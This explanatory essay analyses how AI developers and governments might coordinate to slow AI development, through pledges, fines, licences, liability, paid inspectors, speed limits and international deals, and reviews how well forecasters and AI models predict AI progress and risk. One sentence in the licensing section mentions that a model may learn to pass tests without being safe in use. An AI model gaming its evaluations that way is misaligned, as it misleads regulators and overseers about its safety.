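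*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post, makes the proposal closest to a true assurance contract. It suggests that researchers pledge to stop advancing AI for at least *K* months if at least *N* people at each frontier developer sign the pledge. Requiring signatures at every company keeps the researchers at any one of them from handing the lead to a rival. Signing in public could still harm a researcher's career if the pledge failed, so a bonus, or secrecy until enough people had signed, might make it easier to join. The post doesn't specify *N* or *K*, and suggests first surveying researchers to find out whether they would sign any version.

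## Penalties, payments and private inspectors

A government can order every developer on its territory to take the same precautions, so none has to wait for its rivals to agree. But the government knows much less than the developers about their models, and a developer that expects to get away with breaking a rule may break it. The government therefore has to choose inspections, penalties and payments that make compliance worthwhile.

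### The price of breaking a rule

Suppose a company gains *G* by secretly breaking a safety rule, counting both the precautions it skips and the profit from releasing its model early. The regulator discovers the violation with probability *q* and then imposes a penalty *F*. The company complies if the penalty it expects is at least as large as the gain:

*qF* ≥ *G*

If cheating is worth $2 billion and the regulator catches one violation in four, the penalty must be at least $8 billion to deter it. If the regulator catches four in five, $2.5 billion is enough. In theory, the cheapest policy is to inspect rarely and set very large fines, because raising a fine costs nothing.

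A company can't pay more than it has. If its assets are $5 billion, a fine of $8 billion deters it no more than a fine of $5 billion, so the regulator has to catch at least 40 percent of violations to deter them. Losing a licence or sending executives to prison adds to the penalty, but those penalties have an upper limit too.

Inspectors' mistakes also limit the penalty. If they wrongly find violations at a fraction *f* of honest companies, a company that complies can still be fined, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*F* ≥ *G*. With *q* at 50 percent, *f* at 10 percent and a gain of $2 billion, the fine must be at least $5 billion. An honest company then expects to lose a tenth of the fine. If staying in the market under these rules is otherwise worth $1 billion more to it than leaving, it will stay only if the fine is at most $10 billion, a limit called the participation constraint. Any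 fine between $5 billion and $10 billion satisfies both conditions. If false alarms rise to 30 percent, deterrence requires a fine of at least $10 billion, but honest companies leave if it is above $3.3 billion. No fine then satisfies both conditions, so the regulator has to improve its inspections before it can get stricter.

### A licence that only a safe company wants

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can keep out every company that breaks its rules without losing any that follow them. The regulator can only test a model from outside, and the results depend partly on chance. It charges a fee to enter the market and offers licences whose value depends on the test results, so a company that knows its model breaks the rules expects to lose money by entering.

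Suppose a model must respond safely to more than 90 percent of a certain type of request. A regulator could enforce this rule, without having to prove that anyone broke it, by charging $90 million for a licence that is worth $100 million if the model responds safely to one such request, drawn at random, and nothing if it doesn't. A company whose model is safe 95 percent of the time would expect the licence to be worth $95 million and buy it, while one whose model is safe 80 percent of the time would expect only $80 million and stay out.

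Singh and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, licences of this kind exist only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. Checklists often break this requirement. Suppose a model must be at least 70 percent accurate for each of two groups. One model scores 95 percent for the first group and 60 percent for the second, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a company that picks between them at random for each user scores 77.5 percent for both groups and passes. The regulator could close this loophole only by also rejecting an honest company whose single model scores 77.5 percent for both.

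The result assumes that companies know how well their models perform and care only about expected profit. The licences are also poorly suited to rare disasters. In the example, a company whose model fails catastrophically once in a million requests expects to earn just $100 more than one whose model fails twice in a million, so a regulator would need an enormous number of tests to tell the models apart. As Cotra warned, a model may also have learned to do well on tests without being safe in use.

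### When the damage is larger than the company

Liability law sets a penalty without a regulator having to know beforehand which precautions are worthwhile. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take any precaution that cost less than the expected harm it prevented. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid in full. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this the judgment-proof problem for AI and compares the possible damage to that of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

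Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. It saves society $16 billion on average. But a company with $500 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves the company only $0.5 billion on average. The company doesn't take the precaution because it costs more than that.

Friedman proposes that the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible company cannot, as state guaranty funds do when an American insurer fails. If there are four others, each also with $500 billion, the precaution would save the five companies $2.5 billion in total under this rule. The four would have good reason to press the fifth to take it, or even to help pay for it. Friedman expects companies in this position to monitor one another, share safety tools and insure one another, as many large American law firms do.

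This would use the rivals' expertise, which no regulator can match. But the five companies together could still pay less than a sixth of the damage, and each would prefer the others to do the monitoring. Friedman would also divide the bill according to how risky each company is, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These reflect a company's size much better than its care, so a company that spent heavily on safety might not reduce its share.

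Companies might also take more risks if others had to pay for the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay only after the responsible company had lost everything. That could backfire if the bankrupt company's staff and technology went to a more reckless rival, so Friedman also considers having the others share the cost earlier and making the company repay them over time. These rules would have little effect if courts seldom found AI companies liable, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

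Insurance turns a possible future penalty into a yearly premium. If a company has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, a fair premium for full cover is $100 million, and halving the risk saves $50 million a year. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the company, because its own money is at stake. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends making such insurance compulsory for this reason. But insurers also have limited assets, and there are no past AI catastrophes they can use to set a price. Friedman treats it as uncertain whether commercial cover for AI catastrophes will become available.

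Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thinks insurers, investors or business customers could push AI companies into independent audits even without a law. But customers would mostly want to know that a model works and won't harm them, which is a weaker demand than proof that it won't harm anyone else.

### How to pay an inspector

A government short of experts could license private inspectors. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and every AI company must hire a licensed private regulator to show that it achieves them. Competition among the regulators should lead them to find better and cheaper ways of checking.

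*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows that the effect of private inspectors depends heavily on what the government pays them for. In the paper's model, an inspector first decides whether to invest in good detection. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to take precautions. In the main example, investing costs the inspector 1 and lets it catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while an inspector that doesn't invest catches nobody.

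The government can pay a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company the inspector catches, or it can pay 1.2 routinely and take the money back if the inspector misses one. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a vigilant incentive. The table gives the inspector's payoff under each.

| What companies do | Bounty, invests | Bounty, doesn't invest | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
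| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Take them only if the inspector invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most, because a sensible company behaves well only when somebody can catch it. So an inspector working for bounties who pays 1 for good detection finds nothing to report, and raising the bounty doesn't help because the inspector never collects it. With vigilant payments, the same inspector earns 0.2 by investing in detection and nothing by not investing, because it loses the payment when it fails to catch a company.

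Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 inspectors and 50 companies that copied whichever strategies were earning more. With bounties, inspectors stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no inspectors. With vigilant payments, inspectors often invested where companies would otherwise have taken risks that were bad for society, and the companies became safer. Some inspectors still did nothing, because if companies have become safe out of habit, an inspector earns 1.2 by doing nothing and only 0.2 by investing (middle row).

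In the model, a government inspectorate that caught as many violations as private inspectors and never slacked off made companies even safer. Bova and colleagues still prefer the private market, because the government also slowed companies down where the risk was low and speed was valuable, whereas private inspectors stopped investing where they couldn't deter anyone. This advantage matters less for catastrophic risks because, by their own analysis, too much regulation stops being an important worry once the possible harm to outsiders is large enough.

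Vigilant payments also require someone to find out what the inspectors missed, which the government always does in the model. If it found out only a quarter of the time, an inspector facing companies like those in the bottom row would save 1 by not investing and have a one-in-four chance of losing the payment, so the payment would have to be at least 4. This is the compliance condition applied to the inspector. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would have to monitor AI companies itself.

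### Who hires the inspector

American lawmakers have taken up a version of this idea, in which a government licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) to certify developers. AI Frontiers describes the main state proposals. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the latest legislative session. Virginia has ordered a study. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. The governor signed the law in May 2026, and the pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to the auditing company BABL AI.

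These laws differ in how much they rely on the certifier. SB 813 would have greatly reduced a certified developer's liability risk, so its incentive to take care would have depended heavily on how strict its certifier was. In Connecticut, a certificate will help a company in court but won't fully protect it from liability.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Its other requirements, which increase with the developer's size, include risk-management plans, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that drafted model legislation for IVOs, welcomed a provision that would let the government revoke a verifier's license if its work proves faulty. That resembles a vigilant payment, because the verifier would lose future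 income over what it missed. In mid-September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Supporters argue that existing laws in California, New York and Illinois only require developers to publish their safety plans. A Fathom opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares independent verification to a crash test. Another, in Fortune in August 2026, points out that aircraft makers, drug companies and public companies don't have the final say on their own planes, trials or accounts. The comparison with accounts is less reassuring than it sounds, since companies usually choose and pay their auditors.

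AI Frontiers raises the same objection to IVOs. Under most of these proposals, the developer would choose and pay its certifier, so a strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. Bova and colleagues also expected AI companies to pay more to regulators that judged them favorably. If a certifier saves 1 by doing a poor job and the government finds out half the time, a penalty of 2 is enough to deter it. If leniency also wins the certifier contracts worth 3, the penalty has to be 8.

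The threat of losing a licence might be that large, because a licence is worth many years of fees. But it would be simpler for a regulator to assign each developer a certifier and pay the certifier from a levy on the whole industry, so that certifiers couldn't win business by being lenient. That would remove some of the competition that makes regulatory markets attractive, though certifiers could still compete for the regulator's approval.

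### Which companies a rule should bind

A frontier developer often sells its model to another company, which adapts it for a use such as medical advice. Lawmakers can set safety standards for either company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard applied only to the company adapting the model can make the final product less safe.

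In a simple version of the model, customers pay more for a safer product. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns each company 2, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The developer moves first.

| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Final product must reach 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
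| Developer must reach 1.2 and final product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

If the adapter alone has to meet a standard of 1.9, the developer can stop spending on safety, because it knows that the adapter must make up the difference or leave the market. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.9, although the rule required nothing the companies weren't already doing. Standards that commit both companies to doing more raise safety and leave both better off, because each company's precautions also earn money for the other, which neither takes into account when it acts alone.

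*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells to several competing companies, and finds no such backfiring. A minimum standard for the developer or its customers raises safety or leaves it unchanged. The customers cut their own safety spending when the developer spends more, but never by enough to lower the total. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler model of costs, competition and bargaining. Without a rule, the developer may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry, because its customers keep part of the benefit. A very strict rule could violate the developer's participation constraint and drive it out of the market.

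Both models assume that every company obeys the standard, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The models are therefore more relevant to a chatbot that gives bad legal advice than to loss of control. Still, regulating only the companies that adapt AI models is risky, because economists can get opposite results by changing their assumptions about how safety costs behave, and regulators don't know those costs. A standard for the developer improves safety in Tsoy's model and avoids the worst outcome in Laufer and colleagues' model.

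### A limit on speed

Regulators also have to decide how fast companies may scale up a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by using a technology on a larger scale from learning by waiting. Waiting delays the benefits, but scaling up may be impossible to reverse.

Suppose a technology at full scale is worth 10 a year if it is safe and does 12 a year in damage if it isn't, and the chance that it is safe is 60 percent. Scaling up now, irreversibly, has an expected value of 2.4 over two years (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 24). If a year of waiting would reveal whether the technology is safe, waiting and then scaling up only if it is safe is better, with an expected value of 6. For a company that bears only half the damage, scaling up now is worth 7.2 and waiting is still worth 6, so the company won't wait unless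 somebody makes it.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator limits how far a company can scale the technology to the level the regulator would choose itself, given what it knows at each date. The limit rises as evidence of safety comes in. A company with private bad news can go slower, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society then does at least as well on average as if the regulator had been in control. No other rule gives a better guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much the company cares about harm. This limit is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. A tax, by contrast, might be far too low for a company that expected huge profits.

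The proof assumes that the company agrees with society about which outcomes are good and bad, even if it gives more weight to the gains or less to the harm. It does not cover a company that profits from the harm itself. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who exceeds the cap. Real companies have limited assets, and even METR could measure Anthropic's speed-up only roughly. The result is a good argument for limits that change with the evidence rather than a fixed delay like the waiting period Amodei proposes, but it does not help with measuring speed.

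### Technology in return for restraint

No regulator can fine the United States or China, so any agreement between them has to be worth keeping for both. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the state that is behind gives up its own research and the leader shares some of its technology in return.

In the model, two states accumulate discoveries, any of which may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race begins again. While the deal lasts, the leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets technology for free,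 and there are fewer accidents because only one state does research.

Whether both states accept depends on the size of the lead. In one example, they accept only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a leader that keeps it, but 0.45 to each state once they share it. The payoff is 1 per period for winning the race and −4 for losing it. If the leader is only one discovery ahead, the laggard has a good chance of winning and prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it will probably win anyway and prefers to keep its discoveries.

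Lower stakes make this deal impossible. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader isn't worried enough about losing to share anything, however small its lead. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing even if it gets nothing in return, so a large lead doesn't prevent restraint. If those benefits are very large, the deal fails whatever the size of the lead, because both states want the benefits of their own research too much.

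Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing technology works, even though cash seems simpler. A laggard that has stopped research falls further behind with each discovery the leader makes. Eventually it could no longer compete, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. Foreseeing this, the laggard would resume the race before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. The deal unravels backwards, as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to make its threat to race believable, though in some other cases only cash works.

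The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is Stafford and Trager's main evidence that states accept such bargains. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a treaty that would let five states keep theirs, and they agreed only after the United States and the Soviet Union added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Sharing's contribution to this is less clear. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, and a study finding that states that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons program.

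A similar deal on AI would be harder. Inspectors can usually distinguish a power station from a bomb, but research that makes an AI system more useful may also bring transformative AI closer. The laggard would also have to accept that its rival will get there first. In the model, it accepts this mainly when the breakthrough is probably a long way off, so governments that expect a breakthrough within a few years would have much less reason to agree. The deal doesn't slow the leader down either. Removing the pressure of a close competitor might leave the leader more time for safety work, but the model doesn't cover whether it would do any.

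### What regulators lack

Regulators do not yet have reliable tests of whether a model is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are still notoriously difficult to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Better tests would help more than heavier fines, because they would catch more violations and lead to fewer false accusations against honest companies.

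There may also be too few inspectors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need a licensed verifier if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The newsletter warns that if very few verifiers qualify, long waits for an assessment could work like a ban. A shortage would also weaken the threat to revoke licences. If the country had only three verifiers, they would know that the regulator would lose a third of its inspection capacity by closing one.

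Governments would need enough experts of their own to notice what the verifiers miss, and the power to act on it early. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants it to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses in their precautions before a catastrophe is imminent.

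## How well anyone can forecast AI and its dangers

Inspectors can test only models that already exist. To decide whether to slow down, companies and governments also have to judge what later models will be able to do and how likely those models are to cause a disaster. The best forecasters are good at short-term questions about politics and economics. But they have often underestimated AI progress, and nobody can yet check their estimates of AI's worst dangers.

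### From a question to a probability

Nobody can score a forecast unless it is clear in advance what would count as a yes. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. Many people would call the order a restriction, so a vaguer question would have left the forecasters arguing about who was right.

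Organisers score forecasts with a rule such as the Brier score. After enough questions, they can pick out the forecasters with the best records and rely on them more.

Combining forecasts also improves accuracy. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance and another gives it 80 percent, for an average of 70 percent. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average, while the combined forecast scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and 0.64, or 0.50 on average, while the combined forecast scores 0.49. Lower Brier scores are better, so in both cases the combined forecast does slightly better than the two forecasters do on average.

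The average of several forecasts may still be too close to 50 percent. Suppose two forecasters both started at 50 percent and then found independent evidence. The first now puts the odds at 1.5 to 1 (60 percent) and the second at 4 to 1 (80 percent). Someone who had all the evidence would multiply the odds and get 6 to 1, or 86 percent. Forecasting teams therefore often push the average away from 50 percent, which they call extremising. If the two forecasters had instead read the same report, 86 percent would be overconfident.

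Much of the early evidence for these methods comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, held between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it with teams of trained volunteers, the most accurate of whom it called superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, which is impressive but still covers less than a year.

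### Four months of debate about extinction

In 2022 the institute tried these methods on much longer-term questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median estimates by 2100.

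| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | About 3% |

Most of these figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it. The experts' figure for AI comes from IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The two groups were furthest apart on AI.

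Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much in four months of debate. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions about a future so distant that they were unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

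The tournament's format may also have been partly to blame. In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants said they had exchanged hasty notes with mostly anonymous teammates and waited a long time for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42 percent of them, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members were already worried about AI.

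The format in which people answer may also distort these numbers. When the institute surveyed members of the public about extinction risk, those who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. One of its employees thought the tournament's participants would be less affected by the format, because they had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could account for the difference between 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

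### A record of underestimating AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these questions concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts gave 24.6 percent.

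The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual ones, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

A later survey had better results. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

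| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

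These forecasters were close on research problems and mathematics but too optimistic about bug fixing. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were more bullish about AI than most people, and they overestimated how much the public would worry.

Since mid-2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others regularly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are among the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them in September 2026. Earlier that summer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters had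 given this a 5 percent chance of happening in 2026.

In spring 2026 the panel also predicted the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts and superforecasters had by then raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact, but the median expert still did not expect AI to outperform most professionals at almost all non-physical work until 2050.

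Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate AI's abilities, though not on every measure. It is less clear how much this should count against them. If the tournament's four AI questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a 3-in-100,000 chance of all four results. But the questions were closely related, since better language models helped with all of them. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts therefore regard the record as one big mistake that need not recur. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts a little, works badly for AI.

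The second explanation fits the evidence better. Forecasters were still too cautious in 2026, when the earlier mistake was well known, and the people who did well in the 2025 survey often extended recent trends. Epoch AI thinks forecasters were so far off on cybersecurity partly because they didn't extend those trends.

### AI systems as forecasters

By July 2026, several AI systems could probably forecast short-term events about as well as superforecasters, the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, compares the accuracy of the two groups on a changing set of questions. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

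This happened sooner than forecasters had predicted. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a February survey in which the median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* simply extended the trend and came much closer, with an estimate of November 2026.

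The benchmark has some weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has raised two other objections. *Not So Fast* argues that some of the questions meant to test judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mostly require looking up data. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions scored so far are mostly very short-term. The company has a commercial interest, but both objections are reasonable.

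For some questions, the benchmark also shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than this price and that none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, an AI system could do very well by copying the market price.

Competitions provide separate evidence. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus that no AI had won before. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. But the Cup covers only events up to four months ahead, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares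 such results to exhibition matches.

Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which ten professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Selection matters for bots too, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

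AI systems have already made good forecasts much cheaper, even if they never improve. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Dangers that nobody can score in time

AI models and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel have both estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The panel gave separate estimates for slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. The models' figures are the medians of four leading models in September 2026 and come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

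| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

If experts underestimate AI progress, they probably underestimate the danger too. They estimate the risk by 2050 at 2 percent, or 5 percent if rapid progress were certain. The models' forecasts also differ. For 2050, the forecast from Anthropic's Opus 5 was 1.5 percent and that from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 7.5 percent.

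Other experts gave much more alarming figures in a study described by the University of Queensland (2026). They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy, so a single enormous cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone. Much of the apparent disagreement with the panel may therefore come from the definition.

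Good results on short-term questions are weak evidence about which of these estimates is right. One reason is that rare events provide little evidence. Suppose there were 100 independent dangers as serious as extinction from AI. The chance that none of them happened would be 5 percent if each had a 3 percent probability, and 68 percent if each had a 0.38 percent probability. A hundred cases would therefore give a fairly good idea of which estimate was better. But AI is a single case, and if it did cause extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

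Forecasters also have little to compare AI with. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nothing comparable exists for extinction caused by AI. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but governments still have to judge the risk. A government that ignores every estimate and lets development continue is still assuming that the danger is small enough to accept.

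The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate, so their track records so far don't show whose view of those risks to trust.

### Earlier signs and reciprocal scoring

Researchers have tried two ways around the long wait. One is to look for events in the next few years that would show which side is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about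 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

Such questions are still useful, because a government can act on a warning sign without settling the whole argument. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would save a great many lives in expectation even if they reached only one to five years ahead. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

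The other approach, reciprocal scoring, divides forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Since everyone expects the others to be well informed, the best strategy should be to work out the true answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), using questions whose answers could later be checked. People scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the actual outcomes, and both did better than a group that expected no scoring.

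The method has its own coordination problem. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful work. Each is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always works carefully, and that careful work leads to the same answer, 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

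Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for AI forecasting. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI breakthrough has a 9 percent chance, but expects the other group's median to be 2 percent. Reciprocal scoring rewards her for answering 2. Skilled forecasters have often been wrong about AI in the same direction, so this method could penalise those who notice the error and answer accordingly. There was a hint of this problem in the tournament, where the participants who were best at predicting others' views also gave lower estimates of catastrophe. That could mean they had better judgement, or only that they knew what most people thought.

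Forecasts of other people's opinions are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected after a reader noticed that a 23 percent figure for rapid AI progress by 2030 was a prediction of how many panelists would later say progress had been rapid, not the probability of rapid progress.

### Correcting beliefs about rivals and about danger

Forecasts help coordination most when parties hold false beliefs about one another. Talk of a race can destroy the confidence that a mutual pause depends on, and a forecaster whom both sides trust could restore it. People and AI systems are also good at forecasting questions like whether a rival will build a certain data centre or sign an inspection agreement this year, and both governments can check the forecaster's record.

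Forecasts of a rival's behavior can change that behavior. A forecast that the rival will probably hold back may help bring about a pause, but a forecast that it probably won't could start a race that neither side wanted. Each government also has to trust the source of the forecast. A Chinese official might not trust an American company's model to predict whether American companies will slow down.

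It is much harder to get people to agree about how dangerous AI is. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, but still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. Two governments could therefore accept the same forecasts of AI progress for the next few years and still disagree about whether it was worth slowing down.

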